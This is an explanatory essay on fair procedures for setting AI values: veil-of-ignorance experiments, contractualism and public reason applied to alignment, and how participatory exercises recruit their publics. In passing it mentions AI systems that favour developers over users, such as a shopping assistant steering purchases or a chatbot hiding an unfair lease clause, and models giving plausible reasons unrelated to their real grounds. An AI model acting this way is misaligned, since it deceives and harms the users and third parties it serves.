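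Participants chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. One option was to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping players who already had dense fields. The other was to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants in the control condition knew which field they had when they chose, while those behind the veil found out only afterwards.

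| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, with outcomes shown as bar charts | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference. If half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean 72% of people behind the veil did. The figures for studies 2 and 3 are the most reliable, because those studies were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. The odds ratio of 9.3 in study 1 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

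The percentage of each group that chose to help the worst-off is harder to establish. *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary by Gabriel and McKee (2023) for DeepMind, describes a chart in which almost three-quarters of the people behind the veil made that choice. It describes the control group's share inconsistently, as both about half of that and almost a quarter. Gabriel and McKee also write that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, although the effect in study 5 was not statistically significant.

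Participants in Study 5 saw the same bar charts but no description of the principles. Weidinger and her colleagues suggest that people need principles in words to reason morally about them. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may instead have hinted at the answer a decent person would give. Study 5 was too small to show that the effect disappears without the words, but anyone who uses this method to choose an alignment target should test several wordings.

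### Fairness or caution

When participants explained their choices, those behind the veil were significantly more likely to mention fairness or equality in four of the five studies. In study 1, mentions of fairness predicted participants' choices far better than a questionnaire about risk did, scoring 51% versus 6.5% on a standard measure of fit. Political views predicted almost nothing. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works by prompting people to think about fairness, not only by making them cautious.

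The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the result, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field would be theirs, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone", which could express either fairness or caution. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where participants had nobody else to be fair to.

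The studies don't settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi either. The computer randomly assigned each participant one of four fields, so participants could work out their chances, which Rawls's parties cannot do. They also had only two principles to choose from, and neither was the favourite of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students, a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and her colleagues recommend testing principles of that kind.

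In other situations, reasoning behind the veil may favour saving the greater number. Suppose a self-driving car must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a five in six chance of surviving if the car spared the pedestrians, and a one in six chance if it spared the passenger. Under maximin the two choices are equally good, because the worst outcome of each is death. In experiments with such dilemmas, veil reasoning made people more willing to save the larger group.

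### Whether the choice survives

After the harvest, the researchers assigned participants to a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants had benefited from their original principle but would now be worse off under it. Among these participants in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their choice.

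This gives some support to Rawls's hope that people will go on endorsing what they chose behind the veil. But the comparison is tilted in the veil's favour, because the control participants had known that helping the worst-off would benefit them. Many of them had presumably chosen the principle for that reason, and had no reason to keep it once it no longer did. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle. Even so, a third of the veil group dropped it when it stopped favouring them. A company or government in Ann's position would have far more to gain by doing the same.

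Each participant also chose alone, on behalf of the group, so the studies measured impartial choice, not whether people can agree. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did require agreement, and about a fifth of their groups failed to reach it.

All the participants lived in the United Kingdom. According to Weidinger and her colleagues, veil experiments on other subjects have given fairly stable results across countries. They told PsyPost that they would like to see their own experiments repeated in a wide range of regions and cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

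### Language models behind the veil

Much of the more recent work tests language models instead of people. Without a veil, models seem to favour Harsanyi's position. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation maximised total welfare unless explicitly told to be fair.

Deck and colleagues repeated the Frohlich and Oppenheimer experiment with groups of AI agents, each playing a university student. They then varied the country the models came from and the language of the agents' descriptions.

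| Groups | Average with a minimum | Highest minimum | Other principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents, main experiment | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main experiment, the agents agreed on the students' favourite principle even more often than the students had. But Chinese models chose Rawls's option almost half the time, and Spanish-speaking groups often reached no agreement. *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a workshop poster by Dong, Ma and colleagues, found similar variety among four open models. For example, phi4 tended towards equality, while gemma3 favoured utilitarian or riskier outcomes.

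Such results are doubtful evidence of what rational parties would choose. The agents had no income at stake, since their payoffs were symbolic, and their training data very probably included discussions of Rawls. A developer who used AI agents to choose principles could also keep changing the model or the language until the agents chose the principle the developer preferred. Deck and her colleagues warn against this practice, which they call "translation hacking".

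*Deck's* experiment gave the agents roles to play, but a language model can also be kept from knowing a fact. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people can't erase what they know and can only try to correct for it, whereas a model can remove the biasing details from a question and send the rest to a fresh copy of itself. If a user asks who is right in a quarrel with a flatmate, the copy can judge the quarrel without knowing which of the two is the user. The copy still has the leanings the model acquired in training, and somebody has to decide which details count as biasing.

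Neuman proposes ways to detect those leanings. Researchers would ask a model the same question with no assigned identity, with a particular identity, and behind a veil. They would also describe invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and check whether the model's decision changed when familiar names replaced the invented ones. In another test, the worst-off group would be one that was historically dominant. A model that followed the difference principle would favour that group, while one that had learned which groups usually deserve sympathy might not.

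### Where the veil gives less help

In the harvesting game, everyone could see who was worst off because trees are easy to count. Many disputes about AI systems have no such measure. Suppose people must decide whether a chatbot should write jokes that mock a religion. The veil in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* also hides moral beliefs, so a person behind it does not know whether she will be a believer or a satirist. This gives her a reason to look for a rule that both could accept. But to find the worst-off position, she must compare the believer's hurt with the satirist's loss of freedom, and the veil provides no method for making that comparison.

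People also find it hard to imagine positions they have never occupied. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked welfare claimants and non-claimants in the United States and the United Kingdom whether an AI program should decide welfare claims if it was faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. Participants answered from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), either for themselves or as they thought the other group would.

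In the American sample, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points. The actual difference between the two groups was 5.9 points, so non-claimants would have done about as well by giving their own opinions. In Britain, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses, non-claimants were still wrong by 4.2 points, while claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. These errors are small on a 100-point scale, but they suggest that someone behind a veil of ignorance may imagine a welfare claimant who thinks much as she does.

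Some critics think the veil makes this worse. Neuman cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. A person told to forget her race may also set aside what she knows about racism. Rawls can reply that the parties keep their general knowledge, which includes the facts about racism. But real participants have to learn those facts, and people who have experienced racism are an obvious source.

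The designer of a veil must also decide which positions lie behind it. Suppose policies A and B also affect people who live beside the system's data centres, who would get 30 under A and 5 under B. The lowest score is now 10 under A and 5 under B, so maximin switches to A. Grouping people differently can have the same effect. If Groups 1 and 3 live in one town and the designer treats the town as a single position, its average is 50 under A and 47.5 under B. Group 2 gets 60 under A and 50 under B. Maximin again picks A, although Group 3 still gets only 10.

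On questions such as abortion, the whole dispute may be about which positions to list, since people disagree about whether a foetus should have a place behind the veil. In their Nautilus article *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel say that experiments like theirs cannot by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that democratically legitimate methods are also needed. People could vote on which positions to list, but they would know which were their own.

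## Agreement as the absence of a reasonable objection

People who know which position they hold can still choose fairly if they have to justify their choice to everyone else. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his moral theory on this idea. His parties choose without a veil of ignorance, knowing what they stand to lose, and look for principles that nobody has good grounds to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

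Scanlon assumes that the parties want to find principles that no one could reasonably reject. Ann, who held out for eight of the ten units because she could walk away, was not looking for such principles. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, finds the theory's appeal in its claim that people act morally because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others.

### Comparing objections

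To apply Scanlon's test of *reasonable rejection*, we imagine that people generally follow a principle, work out how that would burden each person, and find the strongest objection any one person has to it. We then do the same for each alternative. The principle fails if the strongest objection to it is stronger than the strongest objection to at least one alternative.

Suppose 100 people use an AI assistant that manages their files. It will delete something irreplaceable belonging to one of them, who will lose 50 units of well-being, but nobody knows in advance who. A safeguard that made the assistant ask before deleting anything would prevent the loss, but the constant questions would lower each user's well-being by 1 unit.

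| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 50 | 100 |
| Each user's expected loss beforehand | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest loss to any one person | 50 | 1 |

The first two rows count against the safeguard, and Harsanyi's chooser would reject it, but the last row counts in its favour. The user who lost her files can object that the others could have spared her a loss of 50 by each giving up 1, and nobody has nearly as strong an objection to the safeguard.

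Maximin also favours the safeguard, but it doesn't always give the same result as Scanlon's test. In the altered version of the public services example, maximin required Group 1 to give up 35 points so that Group 3 could go from 39 to 40. If an objection is only as strong as the loss behind it, Group 1's objection of 35 far outweighs Group 3's of 1. Scanlon lets other things affect the strength of an objection, such as how badly off the person already is and whether she had a fair chance to avoid the harm. This makes his test more sensible than a rule that considers only losses, but harder to apply, because he gives no formula for combining these considerations.

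The result also depends on which alternatives people have considered. Suppose money could fully make up for the lost files. The developer could then leave out the safeguard, collect 0.5 from each user and pay the total of 50 to whoever suffers the loss. Nobody would lose more than 0.5, so users could reasonably reject the safeguard in favour of compensation. If the files were recordings of a dead parent, money might not make up for them, and then users could no longer reasonably reject the safeguard.

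### Adding up small losses

Scanlon allows only objections that individuals have on their own behalf. Users who each lose 1 cannot pool their complaints into a larger one, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under fallen equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many viewers there are, and most people agree.

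The ban on adding up different people's losses is harder to accept when the losses are of similar size. Suppose the developer has time to fix only one of two bugs. One will cost a single user 50, and the other will cost five different users 50 each. All six have equally strong objections, so comparing the objections one against one produces a tie. Scanlon replies that one person on each side would be enough for a tie, so the other four could reasonably reject a principle under which their presence made no difference. Critics think this reply still amounts to adding up the losses.

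It also works only for exact ties. If a thousand users would each lose 49 from the second bug, the single user still has the strongest objection, and the developer would have to help her instead of the thousand. Some philosophers therefore allow smaller losses to count together if each is close enough to the largest one. A thousand losses of 49 would then outweigh one loss of 50, but no number of interrupted football matches would outweigh Jones's shocks. This matches most people's judgements better, though someone has to decide how close the losses must be.

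### Before the harm and after it

The safeguard example also divides contractualists over when to measure an objection. On the *ex ante* view, people's objections depend on their prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Each user has a one in a hundred chance of losing 50, so her objection to leaving out the safeguard is worth 0.5, and her objection to including it is worth 1. On the *ex post* view, a person's objection depends on what actually happens to her. Someone will lose 50, so her objection to leaving out the safeguard is worth 50, even though nobody can identify her yet.

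In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen argues that both views have serious problems. The ex ante view gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. If the developer finds out that the victim will be user 37, her objection rises from 0.5 to 50, although the harm and the number of people who suffer it stay the same. A developer who wanted to avoid paying for safeguards would have a reason not to investigate. Suikkanen adds that the ex ante view leads to objectionable rules. It might allow a rule that forces the loser of a lottery to undergo a lethal medical experiment, because such a rule could improve everybody's prospects until the draw.

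The ex post view is hard to defend for risks that a whole society runs. Suppose the assistant has ten million users and still only one will lose 50. Each user's expected loss without the safeguard is now 0.000005, but the comparison of actual losses is still 50 against 1, so ten million people would have to put up with the questions to protect one. The same reasoning would make it hard to permit air travel, since planes occasionally kill people who gain little from them.

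Small burdens also add up over a person's life. Suppose the original assistant has 100 users and 100 bugs, each bug will harm a different user by 50 units, and each needs its own safeguard that burdens every user by 1 unit. Judged one at a time, every safeguard passes the ex post test by 50 to 1. But each user loses 100 units with all the safeguards and only 50 with none, so everyone would be better off without them. A defender of the ex post view can reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, so the developer should have compared whole policies on safeguards. This seems right, and it means that a developer can't safely use the test to approve features one by one.

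Suikkanen's own proposal, "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. The victim among 100 users lived with a far greater risk than the victim among ten million, so the proposal could require the safeguard for the 100 users but not for the ten million. It would still need a way to weigh a risk against a harm.

### Justifying a rule to the people it affects

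According to the *discourse principle* of Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Habermas uses "discourse" to mean an argument that anyone affected can join, in which they may question any claim and express their own needs, and in which nobody uses force or threats. A product manager could fill in the table about the safeguard alone, but under this principle that would not be enough to justify the rule.

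In the example, the manager assumed that the safeguard would place a burden of 1 on every user. A user who can't use her hands and operates her computer with a single switch may find the constant questions so exhausting that her burden is 60. She would then have a stronger objection than the person who loses the files, and the developer would need a different safeguard. The manager is unlikely to learn this unless the user can tell her.

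The discourse principle is nevertheless partly hypothetical, since it concerns what people could agree to under conditions that no real meeting satisfies. Real meetings run out of time, and confident speakers dominate them. Habermas accepts that legislatures have to vote, and he treats a majority decision as a provisional result that the minority can keep arguing against. One group of AI researchers named a mediation system after him, and a contribution to the *Proceedings of 0th Moral and Legal AI Alignment Symposium* (2025) uses his term "communicative action" for the process of mutual understanding that it describes as necessary for alignment.

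In his later work, Rawls argued that when citizens decide on a constitution or on matters of basic justice, they should give each other only arguments that they can expect other free and equal citizens to accept as reasonable. He called this *public reason*. Suppose a government wants its public health chatbot to refuse questions about contraception. It could offer as a public reason that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about side effects, which a believer and an atheist could check together. "Our scripture forbids it" would not qualify, because people of other faiths have no grounds to accept it.

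This restriction is meant to make an overlapping consensus possible. Rawls contrasts such a consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. Two religions might tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win, and they will stop when one becomes strong enough. If each religion's own beliefs support tolerance, as in an overlapping consensus, it will go on tolerating the other even after it wins. An agreement about AI that countries signed only because none of them was ahead would be a modus vivendi, and the first country to get ahead would have no reason to keep it.

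Rawls had laws and constitutions in mind, but in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argued that AI systems must also meet a standard of public justification when they operate in settings that norms of justice govern. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) draws on public reason for fairness and consensus, two of its criteria for evaluating a model constitution. Survey ratings can show whether people find a constitution fair, but not whether they could defend it to someone who finds it unfair.

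### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) is the fullest attempt to base alignment on justification to others. Gabriel and Keeling argue that two popular alignment targets, doing what people intend and being helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to systems that operate in many domains and affect several parties. In the case of the file assistant, helpfulness counts against the constant questions and harmlessness counts in favour of them, but the second target doesn't specify which should take priority.

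Gabriel and Keeling also argue that people defend targets such as helpfulness and harmlessness with the wrong kind of reason. Saying that a system is helpful and harmless does not justify it to everyone it affects, because they may have quite different beliefs about what is valuable. Gabriel and Keeling propose that the proper target is whatever principles come out of a fair process. Such principles could vary with the context and could meet the standard of public justification.

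The account also identifies forms of misalignment that the other two tend to miss. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* had already suggested that principles should set out the scope of each party's claims. On that view, a system can be misaligned even when it does exactly what its user wants. A chatbot that helps a landlord hide an unfair clause in a lease gives too much weight to the landlord's claims and too little to the tenant's. A shopping assistant that steers people towards its developer's products similarly favours the developer over its users.

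The proposal risks the same regress as a vote on principles, because people who disagree about the lease may also disagree about whether landlords and tenants should have equal numbers of seats in the process. Moving the disagreement to the procedure doesn't yet produce agreement, though it may well be progress, since people often accept a procedure whose results they dislike.

### Norms for a system's social role

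*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting when it can't tell which of two difficult options is better for someone. It would serve its user within limits that protect other people.

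They oppose the common view that alignment means satisfying preferences, and think current training methods already do something else. When annotators compare two replies, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which would make their own lives better. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard. This evidence can be ambiguous, as Bell and colleagues show with the nonsense prompt "I have a flurk in my glooben!" An annotator preferred the longer of two polite replies because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive to her. Her choice alone might suggest that she liked detail. Someone trying to justify a rule to her would need to know her reason.

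Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply Scanlon's idea to copyright. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most said yes, adding up their answers would favour the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, so that they could reasonably reject the majority's preference. A veto is cruder than Scanlon's test, because the test requires an author's objection to be stronger than the objections to the alternative. Under the test, she could probably block a free copy of her whole story but not a one-line quotation in a review.

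Advocates of negotiated norms defend them on practical grounds. Developers don't have to be unusually benevolent, because self-interested parties can all gain from the arrangement. A system can also comply with a limited set of norms more easily than it can work out everyone's preferences, and members of the public can discuss high-level requirements without settling every technical detail.

A bargain has these attractions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding standard, which requires developers to justify a system's norms to each stakeholder on grounds that "none can reasonably reject". The two standards conflict when the parties are as unequal as Ann and Ben. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what makes an agreement fair, so their proposal doesn't settle which standard should take priority.

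Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do discuss what to do if people fail to agree. A system might follow the norms that people would have agreed to, though this carries the risks that Chloe's email archive illustrated. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could use its own. This is a good answer for many disputes, since a church and a secular charity don't need the same chatbot, but it doesn't help when one group's system harms another. For those cases, they mainly offer the hope that people will negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes, for example through minimal safety standards.

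### When people reasonably disagree

A harder problem arises when one system must decide a moral question for people who disagree about it. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) give the example of self-driving cars that could protect younger people rather than older ones. They call a moral disagreement reasonable if each side's worldview is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as freedom of thought and respect for individual rights.

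Schuster and Kilov think there are two kinds of reason to accept a decision one disagrees with. An *epistemic* reason is that the decision is probably correct, which is why patients defer to surgeons. A *political* reason is that a legitimate procedure produced it, which is why losers accept elections. They consider either kind sufficient and don't demand reasons that nobody could reject. So a fair vote against the safeguard could give the user who lost her files a good reason to accept the result, even though she still had the strongest objection to it.

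They conclude that current alignment methods provide neither kind of reason. An AI system can learn to recognise blurred faces from many people's labels of clear ones, and engineers can check its answers against photographs of people they know, but they have no such check for a disputed moral question. If most people in a society wrongly thought that old people's lives mattered less, a system trained on their judgements would learn the same mistake, and more data would not correct it.

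The political reason fails because the people who supply the judgements don't know what policy they are helping to make. Schuster and Kilov compare two ways of deciding whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, voters can debate the policy and see how their votes count. If a system learns a policy from their judgements about individual patients, they can do neither.

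A public vote on a model constitution would not fully solve this. Suppose citizens vote for the principles of a system that advises judges on sentencing, and after training it recommends long sentences for minor drug offences. Schuster and Kilov argue that the citizens could not have foreseen these recommendations and may never fully understand how the system reached them, so the vote did not make them legitimate. The argument seems too strong as it stands, because voters can't foresee how human judges will apply a law either. The difference is that a judge gives reasons and a higher court can overturn her decision.

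Schuster and Kilov's own proposal uses this difference. People accept many decisions by officials they did not elect, such as restrictions on smoking, because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can justify what they do. People could accept decisions by AI systems on the same grounds if the systems were under indirect democratic oversight and gave reasonable justifications that people could contest. The justifications would have to reflect how the systems reached their decisions, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, including one it made on other grounds.

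This proposal is more practical than universal agreement, but an argument that Schuster and Kilov use against other proposals may also apply to it. They reject crowdsourced moral judgements partly because someone who believes in deliberative democracy might have no good reason to accept them. The same person might have no good reason to accept officials and their software either.

### Who decides what is reasonable

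All these views depend on the word "reasonable", and critics suspect that it already contains the moral conclusions the agreement was supposed to produce. Some argue that this makes Scanlon's test circular. Suppose a developer secretly reads its users' messages. If users can reject a principle allowing this because reading private messages is wrong, then the wrongness explains the rejection, and the test adds nothing.

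Scanlon can answer that users don't need to call the practice wrong to object to it. They can say that they lose control over who knows about their lives, while a ban would deprive the developer only of some useful data. Comparing these objections then helps to decide whether the practice is wrong. It could also support an exception, for example if the developer scanned messages automatically for malware and no person saw them. But the view that loss of control matters more than loss of data is itself partly a moral judgement, and Scanlon does not claim that his test can replace judgement.

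The other version of the criticism is that if only reasonable people's objections count, whoever applies the test can secure agreement by calling the people who disagree unreasonable. Schuster and Kilov's definition leaves out anyone whose worldview conflicts with basic liberal values. It clearly excludes a man who wants chatbots to tell women to obey their husbands. Religious parents who don't want an AI tutor to encourage their children to question their faith are a harder case, since they could appeal to tolerance while their critics appealed to freedom of thought. Even the dispute over the safeguard is a reasonable disagreement by this definition, because a utilitarian who cares about the total loss of 100 can be coherent and liberal and still reject Scanlon's way of comparing objections.

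Defenders have a good reply to the demand that nobody be excluded. A procedure that accepted every objection would give the man a veto over any system that treated women as equals. The test can also rule out one of a person's objections without excluding the person. The man can still object if the chatbot leaks his medical records, and that objection counts as much as anyone else's. Like Gabriel's case for agreement, though, this defence is no use against someone who denies that people are equals.

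This reply doesn't settle who should apply the test. A developer might say that the user who lost her files has no reasonable complaint, because she accepted terms of service that warned her. Scanlon gives this argument some support, since he thinks an objection is weaker if the person had a fair chance to avoid the harm. But the developer saves money if the argument succeeds. Habermas would let the user answer that the warning was on page 40 and that her employer required her to use the assistant. Schuster and Kilov would let her take her complaint to someone other than the developer. A small child or a person not yet born would need somebody else to make the complaint.

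## Who counts as affected, and who is asked

Before people can vote on a system's values or complain about them, somebody has to decide who may do so. Suppose a hospital in Leeds uses an AI model to shortlist nurses and wants the public to choose the model's values. A third of the applicants are foreign nurses who live abroad. The hospital could hold a vote on whether to include them, but it would first have to decide whether they can take part in that vote. If it limits the vote to British citizens, it has already excluded them. A group can't decide its own membership by voting, because it needs members before it can vote. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*.

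### Four possible publics

Suppose that twelve recruiters operate the hospital's model and that 3,000 people apply.

| Who gets a say | In the hospital's case | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The 12 recruiters | All 3,000 applicants |
| Citizens | British adults, nearly all of whom will never apply | The 1,000 foreign applicants |
| Everyone subject to the system's decisions | The 3,000 applicants | Patients and recruiters |
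| Everyone affected | Applicants, their families, recruiters, patients, and hospitals abroad that lose nurses | Hard to say |

These groups would probably want different things from the model. The recruiters might care most about speed, the applicants about getting a reason for a rejection, and the patients about whether the new nurses are any good.

The same rules give stranger results for a chatbot that people use worldwide. Counting only its users would include a huge number of people but leave out a tenant whose landlord used the chatbot to hide an unfair clause in a lease. A rule based on citizenship has to specify a country, and choosing the developer's country would let Americans set the values of a chatbot that Nigerians use. A rule that counts people subject to the chatbot's decisions would cover hardly anyone, because it mostly gives advice that people can ignore. If the rule is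 to count everyone the chatbot affects, that may include almost everyone alive.

The last rule, the *all-affected principle*, fits contractualism best, since both Scanlon and Habermas ask whether a rule is acceptable to everyone it affects. It is also the only one of the four that clearly includes the tenant. But who is affected depends on what people decide. The foreign nurses are harmed if the hospital's public votes to give extra points for experience in British hospitals, but the model affects nobody if the public votes to scrap it. To be safe, the organisers would have to include everyone any option might affect, and for a widely used system that group has no obvious limit.

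The principle also doesn't specify how much say each person should have. A rejected nurse has more at stake than someone who might one day be a patient in Leeds. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count all affected actors as stakeholders, and suggest that their weights may need to differ between stages of a system's development. They want the weights to be set democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. This seems reasonable, but choosing the council's members raises the boundary problem again.

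In practice, who is asked often depends on who has access. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives the example of predictive policing systems that learn from biased arrest records. The communities these systems affect most have the least access to correcting them. LaCroix argues for lasting institutions in which affected communities can contest and reshape decisions. Such institutions are probably also the best available answer to the boundary problem. An organiser can draw a provisional boundary, as long as people outside it can find out about it and ask to be included.

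### Finding the participants

Once organisers have chosen a public, they can usually ask only a small part of it. The simplest method is an open call, which anyone may answer. The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Organisers can collect good arguments this way, but they can't reliably tell how common each view is, because the people who answer are those who heard about the call, had time and cared enough to write.

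A *quota panel* gives researchers more control. A survey company keeps a list of people who answer questions for pay, and the researchers specify how many women, young people and so on they want. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. If half the sample are women, but all of them are students with laptops, the sample is still a poor guide to what other women think.

The third method, a *stratified lottery*, is a common way to fill a *mini-public*, a small body of citizens who learn about and discuss a question before giving a view. Organisers invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept, subject to quotas. The quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose 100 people volunteer for ten seats, so a plain lottery would give each a 10% chance. Half of the population lacks a degree, but only 20 of the volunteers do, and only one of those 20 is a man. The organisers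 want five people with degrees and five without, and five men and five women.

They could meet both quotas every time by choosing five women without degrees and five men with degrees, but then women with degrees would never get a seat. Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm in 2021 that avoids such results by making the lowest chance of being chosen as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The table shows this approach's results for the example, first with exact quotas and then with quotas that allow four to six people of each kind.

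| Volunteers | Number | Chance with exact quotas | Chance with looser quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a degree | 19 | 21% | 20% |
| Men without a degree | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Women with a degree | 20 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Men with a degree | 60 | 6.7% | 7.5% |

With exact quotas, the one man without a degree has to get a seat every time, because any panel without him has no room for a woman with a degree. Looser quotas make the chances much more equal, but the mini-public may then have only four members without degrees.

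The exact quotas make up for the fact that fewer people without degrees accepted, though people with degrees might complain that their own chances are lower than everyone else's. If the organisers had invited 5,000 people with degrees and 5,000 without, each group would get five seats for its 5,000 invitations. But the quotas can't correct for any difference in outlook between the 20 people without degrees who accepted and the 4,980 who did not.

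The remaining method is to recruit through communities. *Samiksha*, a project that tests chatbots on questions from Indian users, works with the nationwide workforce of Karya, an Indian data company. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes how community members help write and judge the project's healthcare tests. The whole project has gathered more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages, according to *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025 by the Collective Intelligence Project, one of the organisations behind Samiksha. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, was running workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for these assemblies. Recruiting this way can reach people whom panels miss, but the organisers have to decide which communities to approach, and whoever introduces them to a community influences which members they meet.

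### Whom the main exercises reached

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rate the replies. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Their British and American samples matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and they ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. The data date from a single month in late 2023, but researchers still build on them, for example in the *PRISM-X* (2026) experiments on personalised models.

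For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from four historically marginalised communities: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The participants discussed sample chatbot conversations, and the researchers turned their comments into 38 rules.

*Community Alignment*, a dataset from Meta, is much larger. For it, 3,603 paid annotators in five countries compared sets of four replies (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The dataset was meant to cover people who use generative AI, not the whole population.

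The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs the *Global Dialogues*, a series of online surveys of about 1,000 people each, intended to cover the whole world. Its *2024 Annual Report* states that the first pilot had 1,200 participants in 68 countries and 8 languages, and cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as older methods. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports a more conventional survey, conducted in local languages in 13 countries.

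| Exercise | People | Countries | Languages | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75, by birth | Almost all English | Skews white, Western and educated |
| STELA | 44 | 1 | English | Everyone outside four American groups |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 a wave | Roughly 55 to 65 a wave | 8 in the pilot | Poor match to the world by country, gender and age together |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | 5 | People with no English, older people, the less educated |
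| *Cultural Perspectives* | 5,629 | 13 | Local languages | Only 56 people in Cameroon, against a target of 300 |

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the Global Dialogues the "most representative signal" of what people want from AI. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) tests that kind of claim by comparing the participants in each wave with the world's population. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.83 means 17% of the sample would have to be in a different category to match perfectly. The dialogues score above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for country, gender and age together.

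The last score is low partly because there are so many categories. About 190 countries, two genders and six age bands would give over 2,000 combinations, so even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people would score well below 1. This doesn't explain the score for continents. The total number of participants is also uncertain. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 10,000 for 2025 alone, while the seven waves in *The Global Representativeness Index* add up to 7,522.

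Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about how their recruitment fell short. They aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators needed some English, even to judge replies in Hindi, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to check their explanations. As a result, about four-fifths of the Indian annotators had finished a degree or other post-secondary course.

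To correct some of this, Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave, then used Flanigan's algorithm to select a balanced subset of 2,215 people from those they had recruited. The subset is within ten percentage points of its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, and mostly within five. They did not manage to balance education, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

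### The living people who are usually missing

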